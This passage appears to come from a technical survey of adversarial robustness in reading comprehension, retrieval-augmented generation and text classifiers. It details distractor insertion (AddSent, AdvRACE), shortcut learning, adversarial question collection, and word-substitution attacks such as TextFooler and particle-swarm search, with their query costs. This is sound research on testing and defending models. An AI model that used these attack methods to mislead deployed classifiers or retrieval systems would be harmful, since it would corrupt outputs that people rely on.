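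Wang and Jiang (2018), in *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, built WordNet relations more deeply into a model, using them to help determine which passage words the model connects with each other and with the question. They report that it was significantly more robust to misleading sentences than the leading models of the time. This suggests that the small benefit Wang and Bansal saw without adversarial data may be partly due to how little their two marks can express.

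### The headline figure and the remaining errors

Wang and Bansal report a "36.5% increase in F1 score" in their abstract. This is a gain of 36.46 F1 points on AddSent, from 42.45 for the original model to 78.91 for the model with both the marks and the varied distractors, or a relative increase of 86%. The varied distractors account for 34.5 of those points.

The abstract also reports the increase for "many different types of adversarial evaluation", but the paper gives results for the model with marks only on AddSent. The claim is still roughly right for the training data, since the model without marks gained between 34.5 and 36.0 points on each of the four adversarial sets.

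Wang and Bansal then examined the errors that their best model still made on AddSent. In 46 cases, a third of the total, it chose an answer from inside the distractor. In 88 cases, it failed on a question it had also got wrong without a distractor, so most of the remaining errors came from ordinary difficulty with reading. The counts fit the scores fairly well. AddSent has 1,000 questions, so the 46 distractor errors could account for at most 4.6 points of the 5.6-point gap between the model's scores on ordinary passages and on AddSent.

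Most of the errors inside distractors had one of two sources. Some distractors were malformed and actually answered the question, so these errors are hardly a failure of the model. Others had a changed name, and WordNet doesn't list pairs of names such as ABC and NBC as antonyms. Changed names are also more common than antonyms. Jia and Liang examined 100 distractors that had fooled the BiDAF ensemble and found a changed name in 75 and an antonym in 33, with some sentences containing both. The marks targeted antonyms, the less common change, which may be why they added only two points.

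### Attacks from outside the AddSent family

All four of Wang and Bansal's adversarial test sets are versions of AddSent, and they differ only in the two things that AddSentDiverse varies in training. So they can't show whether the model has learned to check a sentence against the question or only to recognise the style of AddSent's sentences.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, provide a better test. They trained QANet and three pretrained models on AddSentDiverse and tried them on five attacks. Two were AddSent and AddAny, whose strings of words borrow heavily from the question. The other three depend less on the question:

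- AddAnyExtend works like AddAny but also uses words from the passage and other frequent words.
- AddAnsCtx repeats the sentence that contains the answer, with the answer cut out.
- AddNegAns rewrites that sentence as a negative statement about something else, as "I like this book" might become "I do not like this movie".

| F1 before → after training on AddSentDiverse | QANet | BERT-base | BERT-large | ERNIE 2.0 |
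|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 83.3 → 80.7 | 88.4 → 88.3 | 90.6 → 90.4 | 92.5 → 92.2 |
| AddSent | 48.0 → 73.4 | 49.9 → 80.4 | 60.2 → 86.3 | 64.8 → 89.1 |
| AddAny | 54.8 → 54.3 | 47.8 → 84.9 | 60.4 → 87.3 | 68.2 → 90.0 |
| AddAnyExtend | 63.7 → 61.2 | 52.8 → 61.2 | 64.1 → 70.5 | 68.7 → 74.7 |
| AddAnsCtx | 78.1 → 74.5 | 74.4 → 76.9 | 81.1 → 82.2 | 86.8 → 88.3 |
| AddNegAns | 79.8 → 75.7 | 69.9 → 73.5 | 80.1 → 82.4 | 89.1 → 88.1 |

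All four models gained at least 24 points on AddSent, but the average gain on the last three attacks was 1.7 points. Part of the difference arises because AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns did less harm to begin with, which left less to recover. But AddAnyExtend had lowered BERT-large's score by 26.5 points, nearly as much as the 30.4 points for AddSent, and training recovered only 24% of that loss, compared with 86% for AddSent.

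The AddAny results are more encouraging. The three pretrained models improved by 22 to 37 points on this attack, whose word strings look nothing like AddSent's grammatical sentences. So these models learned something beyond the style of AddSent's rules, most likely to discount text that repeats the question's words without answering it. QANet did not, and it got worse on every attack except AddSent. The AddAny gains may overstate the improvement, however. The examples seem to be stored ones made against earlier models, since fresh AddAny searches had pushed the 2017 models below an F1 of 12.

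Maharana and Bansal ran a similar check on RoBERTa, another pretrained model, using a later version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer. Training on one AddSentDiverse example for each original raised its score on passages with two distractors from 45.31 to 76.52. But the same training lowered its score from 77.75 to 70.91 when the attack added a distractor and also removed the sentence with the correct answer, so that the right response was to give no answer. A model that had learned to recognize that a distractor does not answer the question would reject it whether or not the real answer was present. RoBERTa seems to have learned only to prefer the real answer when both are present.

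Training on distractors may also make a model oversensitive to harmless changes of wording. When all the adversarial examples in Zhou and colleagues' training data were meaning-changing, Mnemonic Reader scored an F1 of 52.0 on examples reworded with synonyms, compared with 67.0 without adversarial training. BERT-base scored 26.4, compared with 73.1. However, those training examples included many unanswerable questions as well as AddSent distractors, and Zhou and colleagues noticed that most of their models tended to answer "unanswerable", which may explain some of the drop.

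Maharana and Bansal, however, found that AddSentDiverse training raised RoBERTa's score from 71.97 to 77.28 on passages where synonyms replaced words in the sentence containing the answer. Training on distractors therefore does not necessarily make a model oversensitive, at least when the training data includes an ordinary example alongside every altered one. The training helped very little with rephrased questions, on which RoBERTa's score rose from 43.67 to 45.23. Before any adversarial training, the model had scored 81.17 on the original wording.

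## What retrained reading models learn, and whether other training data helps

Wang and Bansal's tests don show whether their model compares each sentence with the question or only detects inserted sentences and rejects any answer they contain. Inserting a sentence with the correct answer would distinguish the two, because only a model that compares sentences with the question would accept that answer.

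Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, and their retrained model chose a wrong answer about four times out of five.

### Inserting the correct answer

Si and colleagues used RACE, a collection of exam questions with four options each. Their benchmark, AdvRACE, attacks the 4,934 test questions in four ways:

- AddSent inserts misleading sentences into the passage.
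- CharSwap misspells important words by swapping neighbouring letters.
- Distractor Extraction replaces the three wrong options with phrases that a model picks out of the passage.
- Distractor Generation replaces the wrong options with ones that a language model writes.

In the last two names, "distractor" has the meaning it has for exam setters, a wrong option.

This version of AddSent alters the question much as Jia and Liang's does, but inserts "not" if it finds nothing to replace. It then joins the altered question to one of the wrong options and puts the result at a random place in the passage. It does this twice, with different replacement words and a different wrong option each time. For example, one question asks what Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to do, and the correct answer is to provide money for a skateboard park. One of the two inserted sentences is "Zimmerman was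 trying to dissuade Mr. Morrison to build an art centre for children."

Si and colleagues trained RoBERTa on RACE alone and on RACE plus altered copies of a quarter of its training questions. Adversarial examples therefore made up 20% of the augmented data, the same share as in Wang and Bansal's experiment. Another model trained on examples from all four attacks.

| Accuracy on | Trained on RACE only | RACE and AddSent | RACE and all four attacks |
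|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 83.7 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| AddSent | 62.3 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| CharSwap | 69.4 | 67.5 | 75.4 |
| Distractor Extraction | 48.8 | 47.0 | 89.9 |
| Distractor Generation | 68.9 | 66.6 | 87.8 |
| Correct answer inserted | 95.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |

Training on AddSent raised the score on that attack by 25.7 points and lowered the score on each of the other attacks by about two. The retrained model also scored higher on attacked passages (88.0) than on ordinary ones (82.1), which is suspicious because a misleading sentence shouldn't help a careful reader. The inserted sentences can help here because each names a wrong option. A model that has learned to reject any option it finds in an inserted sentence can eliminate two of the four options without understanding the passage, then guess between the other two and be right half the time.

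The last row comes from what Si and colleagues call a diagnosis set, which inserts the unaltered question joined to the correct answer. This makes the questions easier for the model without adversarial training, which scored 95.8. The AddSent-trained model scored 19.7, below the 25 expected from guessing.

Such sentences were always misleading in training, so a model could reasonably learn to ignore them. A model that ignored the insertion would have scored about 82, because the rest of the passage still supports the correct answer. This model scored 19.7, which is worse than chance, so it must have treated the insertion as evidence against the option it contained, even though the inserted sentence now matched the question word for word.

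### Answering from the options alone

The diagnosis set can't explain the high scores on the two attacks that replace options, since those attacks don't change the passage. For these, Si and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa on the four options without the passage or question. It picked the correct answer 39.8% of the time with RACE's own options, 73.8% with extracted wrong options and 83.7% with generated ones, compared with 25% for guessing.

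Nobody can answer a question without knowing what it is, so the clue has to be in the options. A person wrote the correct answer and a program produced the other three, and the difference often shows. In the skateboard example, only the correct option reads like something an examiner would write. The extracted options are "build the ramps", "provide" and a long fragment that runs from repairing the fence into the next clause.

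Researchers call such a clue an artefact, a by-product of how the data was made that happens to predict the label. RACE's human-written options contain some artefacts too, or RoBERTa could not have reached 39.8%. Generated options contain far more, and training on them rewards a model for recognising the generator's style. When given the passage and question as well, a model trained on Distractor Generation scored 86.5 on that attack, only 2.8 points more than RoBERTa scored from the options alone.

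One result seems to be evidence against this: training on Distractor Extraction raised the AddSent score from 62.3 to 76.2, even though the AddSent test uses RACE's own options. Si and colleagues suggest that the training made the model rely less on matching text. But the model may simply have learned to reject any option that appears word for word in the passage. That rule works in training, where extracted options appear verbatim and correct answers do not, and on AddSent, which inserts wrong options verbatim. It would also explain why the model trained on all four attacks did even worse on the diagnosis set than the one trained on AddSent alone.

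### Whether AddSentDiverse has the same flaw

These insertions differ from Wang and Bansal's in ways that could matter. AddSentDiverse inserts one distractor instead of two and takes its fake answer from another question in the training set. In AdvRACE, the fake answer is one of the four options the model must choose from, so rejecting it leaves only three, whereas rejecting one span in SQuAD leaves every other span in the passage.

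The answer format also affects what the diagnosis would show. If a multiple-choice model rules out an option because of an inserted sentence, it can no longer choose that answer. A SQuAD model that did not mark "Prague" in an inserted sentence could still mark "Prague" where it originally appeared and get full credit. An AddSentDiverse-trained model might therefore do fairly well on the same diagnosis even if it had learned the same rule.

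This makes AdvRACE weak evidence against AddSentDiverse, but it doesn't show that AddSentDiverse avoids shortcuts. Si and colleagues' insertions also had random positions and varied fake answers, and RoBERTa still found a shortcut. The small loss on ordinary passages isn't reassuring either, since RoBERTa lost only 1.6 points on ordinary questions but failed the diagnostic test badly.

Si and colleagues ran the diagnosis only on models trained on RACE. Liu and colleagues' tests of AddSentDiverse-trained models cover more kinds of attack, but all five insert misleading text, so rejecting inserted text would never lower a model's score. Maharana and Bansal's test without the answer sentence comes closer to detecting this behavior, and there the training lowered the score. A more decisive test for SQuAD would replace the sentence containing the answer with a plain restatement of the question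 and its correct answer, so that a model that rejected the new sentence would get the question wrong.

### Letting the model choose the distractor

A model can learn a recipe more easily if every adversarial example follows the same one. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a method of their own that has no rules for building a sentence. It looks for whatever ten words mislead the current model, which restores the inner search of the min-max formula that AddSent training leaves out. It works in rounds of three steps:

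1. With the model's parameters fixed, the method inserts ten vectors between two sentences of the passage. Each one is a weighted mixture of the vectors of up to 200 candidate words:

$$e'_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the vector of candidate word j, and the weights at each position i are positive and add up to 1. Because the weights can change gradually, the method can use gradients to adjust them until the model tends to choose a span inside the inserted text as its answer and gives the real answer a low probability.

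2. At each position, it keeps only the word with the largest weight. This turns the mixtures into actual text.

3. It adds the altered passages to the training data and retrains the model. The next round searches for the retrained model's weaknesses.

The method runs for at most five rounds, each using 5% of the training questions. To vary the examples, it also makes some insertions more similar to the wording of the question or the answer sentence and others less similar. The inserted strings are gibberish, such as "exactly player maybe are burnt tend think exactly off best burnt", which misled QANet.

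Averaging Liu and colleagues' scores over their four models (QANet, two sizes of BERT, and ERNIE 2.0) gives these changes in F1:

| Test | Training on AddSentDiverse | Training on the model-driven examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| AddSent | +26.6 | +4.4 | +26.8 |
| AddAny | +21.3 | +24.9 | +23.9 |
| AddAnyExtend | +4.6 | +11.2 | +9.8 |
| AddAnsCtx | +0.4 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
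| AddNegAns | +0.2 | +2.0 | +2.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their approach improves robustness more generally, citing the last three attacks, where their examples added 4.7 points on average, more than AddSentDiverse did. But most of that average gain comes from AddAnyExtend, which inserts ungrammatical strings of words much like those their method generates. The gains are 0.9 and 2.0 points on the two attacks that adapt real sentences from the passage. On AddSent, which uses grammatical distractors, the gain is 4.4 points, a sixth of the gain from AddSentDiverse.

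Training on gibberish mostly protects a model against gibberish, while training on AddSent's sentences protects best against AddSent. Training on both gives roughly the better of the two results on most attacks. These gains are useful if one knows which attacks to expect, but they are little evidence that either kind of example teaches a model to check whether a sentence answers the question.

### Questions that people write to beat a model

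People can vary their attacks more than a program can. In adversarial data collection, a worker writes a question about a passage, sees how a model answers, and tries to make it fail. The passage is unchanged, so there is no inserted sentence to detect. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo and colleagues (2020) collected questions this way against BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. Training on these questions improved performance on adversarial tests, though results varied with which model the workers had tried to beat and which model was trained on the questions.

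That leaves open whether it matters that the questions are written to fool a model, since any new questions might help. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They randomly assigned workers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool ELECTRA, or ordinary questions with no model involved. Everyone worked from the same pool of passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions on each. All workers earned a base rate of 75 cents per passage. Those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled their pay.

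For the comparison with BERT, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contains only questions that fooled BERT. The second has the same number of questions for each passage, drawn at random from all those that workers wrote while trying to fool BERT, including failed attempts. The third takes the same number from workers who wrote ordinary questions. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 after training on each set.

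| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 71.2 | 69.8 | 65.3 |
| *Beat the AI*, written against RoBERTa | 32.2 | 31.6 | 23.4 |
| *Beat the AI*, written against BERT | 42.5 | 43.6 | 32.1 |
| *Beat the AI*, written against BiDAF | 61.9 | 63.4 | 55.0 |
| SQuAD | 77.6 | 81.4 | 82.2 |
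| NewsQA | 50.7 | 56.1 | 61.9 |
| SearchQA | 21.5 | 23.6 | 33.0 |
| DROP | 46.8 | 51.2 | 38.9 |
| Average of 12 existing datasets, including the last four | 51.0 | 55.6 | 57.5 |

Training on the adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, including ones that different researchers had collected against different models. The gains transferred more widely than those from AddSent training did in AdvRACE. But on the twelve existing datasets, ordinary questions were better training data on average. The gap was wider for BERT, which did significantly better on nine of the twelve after training on ordinary questions, by more than ten points of exact match on six of them.

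DROP is an exception. It requires arithmetic and similar reasoning, and it also includes only questions that models had got wrong. In samples of 100, Kaushik and colleagues found 7 questions that needed numerical reasoning among the ordinary ones, 11 among those that fooled BERT and 18 among all attempts to fool it. Trying to fool the model changed what people asked about. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. Workers had probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and stopped asking for them. Training on their questions therefore gives a model fewer examples of a very common kind of question.

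In practice, the effect of adding the new questions to existing data matters more. RoBERTa trained on 23,100 existing questions averaged 59.1 on the twelve datasets. Adding the ordinary questions raised the average to 61.4, and instead adding all the questions written to fool BERT, whether or not they succeeded, raised it to 60.3. Adding only those that succeeded lowered it to 55.8.

Kaushik and colleagues infer that trying to fool a model shapes the data more than succeeding does. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model also seems to do harm, perhaps partly because some are mislabelled. If a worker marks the wrong answer to a question, a model that answers correctly appears to have failed, so the question is kept. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check about a fifth of the questions, which would have caught only some of these errors.

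The same risk applies to generated questions. Kaushik and colleagues mention an earlier project that automatically generated questions from news articles and kept only the ones a model answered wrongly. Such a program can produce far more questions than paid workers can, but it combines the selection effect with the artefacts that Si and colleagues found in generated options.

### Language models and misleading search results

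Many reading models now work inside larger systems, such as retrieval-augmented generation, where a search engine finds passages related to a question and a language model answers with those passages in its prompt. Some passages are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, so they act as distractors even without an attacker. They also have an advantage over generated distractors as training data, because people wrote them for other purposes and a model can't reject them by recognising a generator's style.

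In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023), Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, on passages of this kind. They used 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and about 500 from each of two datasets whose questions take several steps to answer. Each example included, with equal probability, the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question.

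Before fine-tuning, a random passage in the prompt lowered the model's score by more than 10 points on average. After fine-tuning, the model did about as well with random passages as a model that Yoran and colleagues had trained and tested without any passages. Compared with training on top results only, mixing in bad passages raised the score by 3.2 points when the test passage was random, but by only 0.4 when it was a low-ranked result and 0.2 when it was the top result. The mixed training therefore helped mainly with passages that are easy to recognise as irrelevant. Low-ranked results are more like AddSent's distractors. In 77% of the errors they caused on Natural Questions before fine-tuning, the wrong answer came from the passage.

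These tests use the same kinds of passages as the training. When Yoran and colleagues switched to a different search system, mixed training still scored 0.3 points higher than training on top results.

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, brought back the min-max formula. Their method, RAAT, prepares four versions of each of 4,500 training questions. One has only a passage with the correct answer. The others add an unrelated passage, a related passage without the answer, or a passage in which a wrong answer replaces the correct one. At each step, the method computes the loss on all four and trains mainly on the worst:

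$$L = L_{\max} + 0.1\,(L_{\max} - L_{\min})^2$$

The second term discourages large differences between the versions. RAAT also trains the model to identify which kind of passage it has received. Because the perturbation set has only four members, the inner search can try them all and always find the true maximum. However, the training doesn't cover any perturbations outside those four.

| Llama-2-7B, F1 after training on | Correct passage only | With an unrelated passage | With a related passage | With a falsified passage |
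|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.6 | 56.1 | 53.1 | 51.8 |
| Correct passages only | 80.3 | 79.3 | 73.3 | 73.1 |
| Yoran and colleagues' mixture | 80.1 | 79.3 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| All four versions | 85.5 | 85.3 | 83.1 | 83.3 |
| The worst of the four (RAAT) | 87.2 | 86.8 | 85.1 | 86.3 |

RAAT averaged 86.4, 2.1 points above training on all four versions and 8.9 above Yoran and colleagues' mixture. Part of the 8.9-point gap is unrelated to distraction. Training on all four versions, which showed the model each question four times, also raised the score with only the correct passage from 80.1 to 85.5. A fairer measure of robustness is how much a falsified passage lowers each model's score. The drop was 7.2 points after training on correct passages, 4.6 with the mixture, 2.2 with all four versions and 0.9 with RAAT.

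The last figure seems suspiciously high, because a reader who knows nothing about the subject can only guess which passage to believe when one gives the correct answer and another gives a false one. The model may be drawing on facts it learned before the retraining. It may also have learned to detect signs of editing, since the same procedure produced the falsified passages in both the test and the training data. Fang and colleagues tested RAAT only on the three kinds of bad passage it had trained on, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

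Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, varied the sources of distraction much more. They first measured how distracting a passage is. They gave a language model a question q and an irrelevant passage p, with instructions to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain the answer. The passage's distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

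$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

Scores from different language models agreed closely on which passages were most distracting. With better search, the irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking were more distracting because they looked more relevant. Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write distracting passages, such as ones that mention a wrong answer only to deny it or that present it as a possibility. For about 48% of questions, another method found a more distracting passage than their best search system did.

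They trained on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages. For half of the questions, one passage was relevant and the other four were the most distracting available. For the other half, all five were distracting, so the model had to answer from memory. For comparison, they trained other models on ordinary search results and on results that a second model had re-ranked. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on new questions from the same dataset.

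| Passages in the test | No fine-tuning | Trained on search results | Trained on re-ranked results | Trained on the most distracting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 48.2 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| Re-ranked results | 50.7 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 50.8 |
| Most distracting passages | 31.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 47.6 |
| Overall | 40.3 | 46.9 | 47.0 | 49.4 |

Training on the most distracting passages gave the best overall score, but only because of its score on that same kind of passage. On ordinary search results, it scored 3.1 points lower than training on search results did. The overall scores are also consistent with an average that gives the most distracting passages half the weight. If the three kinds of passage were weighted equally, the lead over training on search results would shrink from 2.5 points to about 0.6.

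The gain also came from questions for which no passage contained the answer. Accuracy on these was 32.0, compared with 21.0 after training on search results. When a relevant passage was present, accuracy was slightly lower, at 59.8 compared with 62.4. This suggests that the model had learned to rely more on its memory and less on the passages, which is a different skill from telling a relevant passage from a distracting one. It is a reasonable response to training data in which half the examples had no useful passage.

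The results on other datasets are better for the smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Training it on distracting passages from Natural Questions instead of search results raised its accuracy on TriviaQA and WebQA by about seven points, and it stayed ahead even when the test used ordinary search results. So the benefit carried over to new questions, but the distracting passages in those tests came from the same methods as in training.

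None of these groups fine-tuned a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and much larger models may have less to gain. But large models could still be distracted as of 2025. Amiraz and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B without fine-tuning it, and its accuracy fell from 81.1 to 75.2 when they added one highly distracting passage to the correct one.

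## Searching for word substitutions that fool a classifier

A word-substitution attack on a classifier has to change the original text, whereas an attack on a reading model can add a sentence and leave the passage intact. Changing the text is difficult because the attacker has to search an enormous number of word combinations for one that flips the prediction, and the original label must still be correct for the altered text.

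### The number of altered texts

Suppose a text has N words and each word has M substitutes. Every position then has M + 1 options, the original word or one of its substitutes, and the options multiply from one position to the next. Leaving out the unaltered text, the number of altered versions is

$$(M+1)^N - 1$$

A 20-word sentence with five substitutes per word has about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ possible versions. At a million versions a second, a classifier would take about 116 years to process them all.

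Many attacks cap the share of words they may change, but this helps less than one might expect. Take a 200-word review with 20 substitutes for each word and a cap of 10%, or 20 changed words. For each number k of changed words, the attacker can choose the positions in $\binom{200}{k}$ ways and the substitutes in $20^k$ ways:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} \binom{200}{k}\, 20^k \approx 1.7 \times 10^{53}$$

The effect of one substitution on the prediction depends on the words around it, including other substitutes, so the best choices made separately may not be the best together. If each effect were fixed, the attacker could test the 4,000 single substitutions one at a time and combine the best, and the size of the set would not matter. Because the effects interact, the inner maximum of the min-max formula is a combinatorial search, and in practice every attack uses a heuristic that searches only a tiny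 part of the set.

### The parts of an attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, present a software library that builds attacks from four interchangeable parts:

- The goal defines success. For a classifier it is usually any wrong label, though an attacker may want a particular one.
- The transformation proposes changes, such as replacing a word with one of its near neighbours among word vectors.
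- The constraints reject some of the proposals, for instance those that change a word's part of speech.
- The search decides which of the remaining changes to try, and in what order.

The transformation and the constraints determine the perturbation set, and the search affects only how well the attack explores it. An attack can therefore succeed more often than its predecessor because it searches better or because it allows more perturbations.

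TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, first replaces the words that most influence the classifier's prediction. It picks substitutes from the 50 nearest neighbours in word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together. Each substitute must have the same part of speech and keep the text similar enough to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. On IMDB reviews, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6% by changing 6.1% of the words. In one example, replacing "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" switched a BERT classifier from 99% confidence in "positive" to almost complete confidence in "negative".

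PWWS replaces words with WordNet synonyms and does not otherwise check that the meaning is preserved. It ranks words by combining how much the model depends on each one with how much its best substitute hurts the model's prediction. BAE, by Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), masks a word and uses BERT as a language model to propose replacements. It can also insert new words.

The fourth attack, from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019), is usually called PSO after its search method, particle swarm optimisation. It takes substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning. Two words can replace each other if a sense of one has the same description as a sense of the other. HowNet yields more substitutes than WordNet, which lists few synonyms for many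 words and none for most names.

### A greedy search by hand

In an example with invented confidences, a classifier labels the review "A superb cast lifts a thin story" positive with a confidence of 0.92. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence falls. It then rules out replacing function words such as "a".

| Deleted word | Confidence in "positive" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
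| superb | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| lifts | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| cast | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| story | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| thin | 0.95 | −0.03 |

The search starts with "superb". Suppose three substitutes pass the constraints, with "excellent" giving 0.90, "wonderful" 0.87 and "splendid" 0.71. None flips the prediction, so the search keeps "splendid", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "lifts". With "splendid" in place, "raises" gives 0.61, "elevates" 0.46 and "hoists" 0.35. The last two change the prediction to "negative". TextFooler then chooses whichever the sentence encoder rates as closer to the original, say "elevates", and returns "A splendid cast elevates a thin story."

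This took 14 queries to the model: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the substitutes. Trying every combination of three substitutes for five words would have taken 1,023 queries.

The saving makes the search less thorough. The search stopped at the first flip and chose "elevates" over the more damaging "hoists", so it did not return the worst case in the min-max formula. It also never reconsidered "splendid". If the only successful combination had been "wonderful" with "hoists", the search would have missed it, and the classifier would have wrongly appeared robust on that review.

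### What a better search costs

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods while holding the transformation and constraints fixed. Some methods rank the words once and then work down the list, as in the example. Ranking by deletion takes one query per word, while ranking by gradient takes a single forward and backward pass through the model to measure how strongly the loss responds to each word's vector. The gradient method requires access to the model's internals, which a trainer has but an outside attacker usually lacks.

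Other methods work on several altered texts at once. Beam search tries every one-word substitution in each of its best texts so far and keeps the best results, eight in the version shown below. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. In each round it mixes words from pairs of texts, favouring the more successful ones, then replaces a random word in each resulting text with its best substitute. Particle swarm optimisation also uses 60 texts for up to 20 rounds, but it considers substitutes for every word of every text. It moves each text towards its own best earlier version and towards the best version found for any text.

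The table gives results for attacks on BERT that use substitutes from the adjusted word vectors. The second column shows how the number of queries grows with the number of texts, p, and the number of rounds, g. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

| Search | Growth | Yelp: success | Yelp: queries | Rotten Tomatoes: success | Rotten Tomatoes: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | N × M | 29.9% | 61 | 17.6% | 12 |
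| Gradient ranking | N × M | 33.2% | 55 | 19.8% | 14 |
| Deletion ranking | N × M | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × M | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Beam search (8 texts) | 8 × N² × M | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Particle swarm | g × p × N × M | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

On Yelp's long reviews, particle swarm search had a success rate 13.5 percentage points higher than deletion ranking but used 107 times as many queries. On single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, beam search succeeded as often as particle swarm search with far fewer queries, and deletion ranking was no better than taking the words in random order.

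In adversarial training, the number of queries grows with the size of the training set. Attacking all 30,000 Yelp reviews that Yoo and Qi used for training would take about 1.7 million queries with gradient ranking and about 600 million with particle swarm, if every attack took as many queries as the average successful one. The trainer would then have to repeat much of this as the model changed. Yoo and Qi's own attack uses gradient ranking for this reason, although it can succeed less often than slower methods. With HowNet substitutes on Yelp, Yoo and colleagues found that it succeeded 77.6% of the time, compared with 91.9% for deletion ranking.

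The choice of substitutes and constraints mattered much more than the search. Deletion ranking succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews with the adjusted vectors, 54.3% with WordNet and 91.9% with HowNet. Confusing the effects of these choices with those of the search can lead to wrong conclusions about which attack is better. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than an earlier attack based on the genetic algorithm had achieved, but this was because TextFooler allowed looser substitutions. When Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) gave both searches the same constraints in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often on Rotten Tomatoes, by 95.0% to 91.1%.

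### When the altered text deserves a new label

A looser attack succeeds more often partly because some of its substitutions change the correct answer. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, gives an example in which an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier correctly changed its answer from negative to positive, but this was counted as a successful attack. Adversarial training on that example would train the model to label "the acting is enthusiastic" as negative, which would affect its accuracy on ordinary text.

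Substitutes written by a language model can still change a sentence's meaning. "Good" and "bad" both fit the gap in "the food was ___", so a model that fills gaps can easily generate either. Garg and Ramakrishnan report that BAE's examples are more grammatical and coherent than those of earlier attacks, which is plausible, but a coherent sentence can still mean the opposite of the original.

Morris and colleagues tested how well two attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack, preserved the meaning of the original text. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, and proposed a minimum average of 4 ("agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples. Judges shown a mix of real and altered film reviews correctly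 identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then built a stricter version of TextFooler. The original had accepted substitutes whose word vectors had a similarity as low as 0.5, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. (Jin and colleagues' paper gives 0.7, but later evaluations list 0.5.) The stricter version required a similarity of at least 0.9 for words and 0.98 for whole texts, and rejected any substitution that introduced a grammatical error.

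| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), original attack | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), stricter attack | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – |
| Success against BERT, original attack | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% |
| Success against BERT, stricter attack | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of this drop. Removing it raised the attack's success rate on Yelp from 5.3% back to 74.6%, whereas removing the limit on sentence similarity raised it only to 22.9% and removing the grammar check to 5.8%. A sentence encoder is probably a weak safeguard because changing one word barely changes the vector for a long text, even if that word reverses the verdict.

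### The estimate that 96 to 99% of attacks are invalid

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) go further in *BERT is Robust!*, where they estimate that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack did not preserve the meaning of the text. BERT-Attack is similar to BAE but has a much looser limit on sentence similarity. They tested the attacks on BERT, trained on Yelp reviews of under 80 words and on AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic.

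This figure is based on crowdworkers' ratings of short excerpts, not whole attacked texts. They saw 100 substitutions from each attack, each in an 11-word window, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the change preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues counted a substitution as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree"). About 24% of TextFooler's substitutions passed, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

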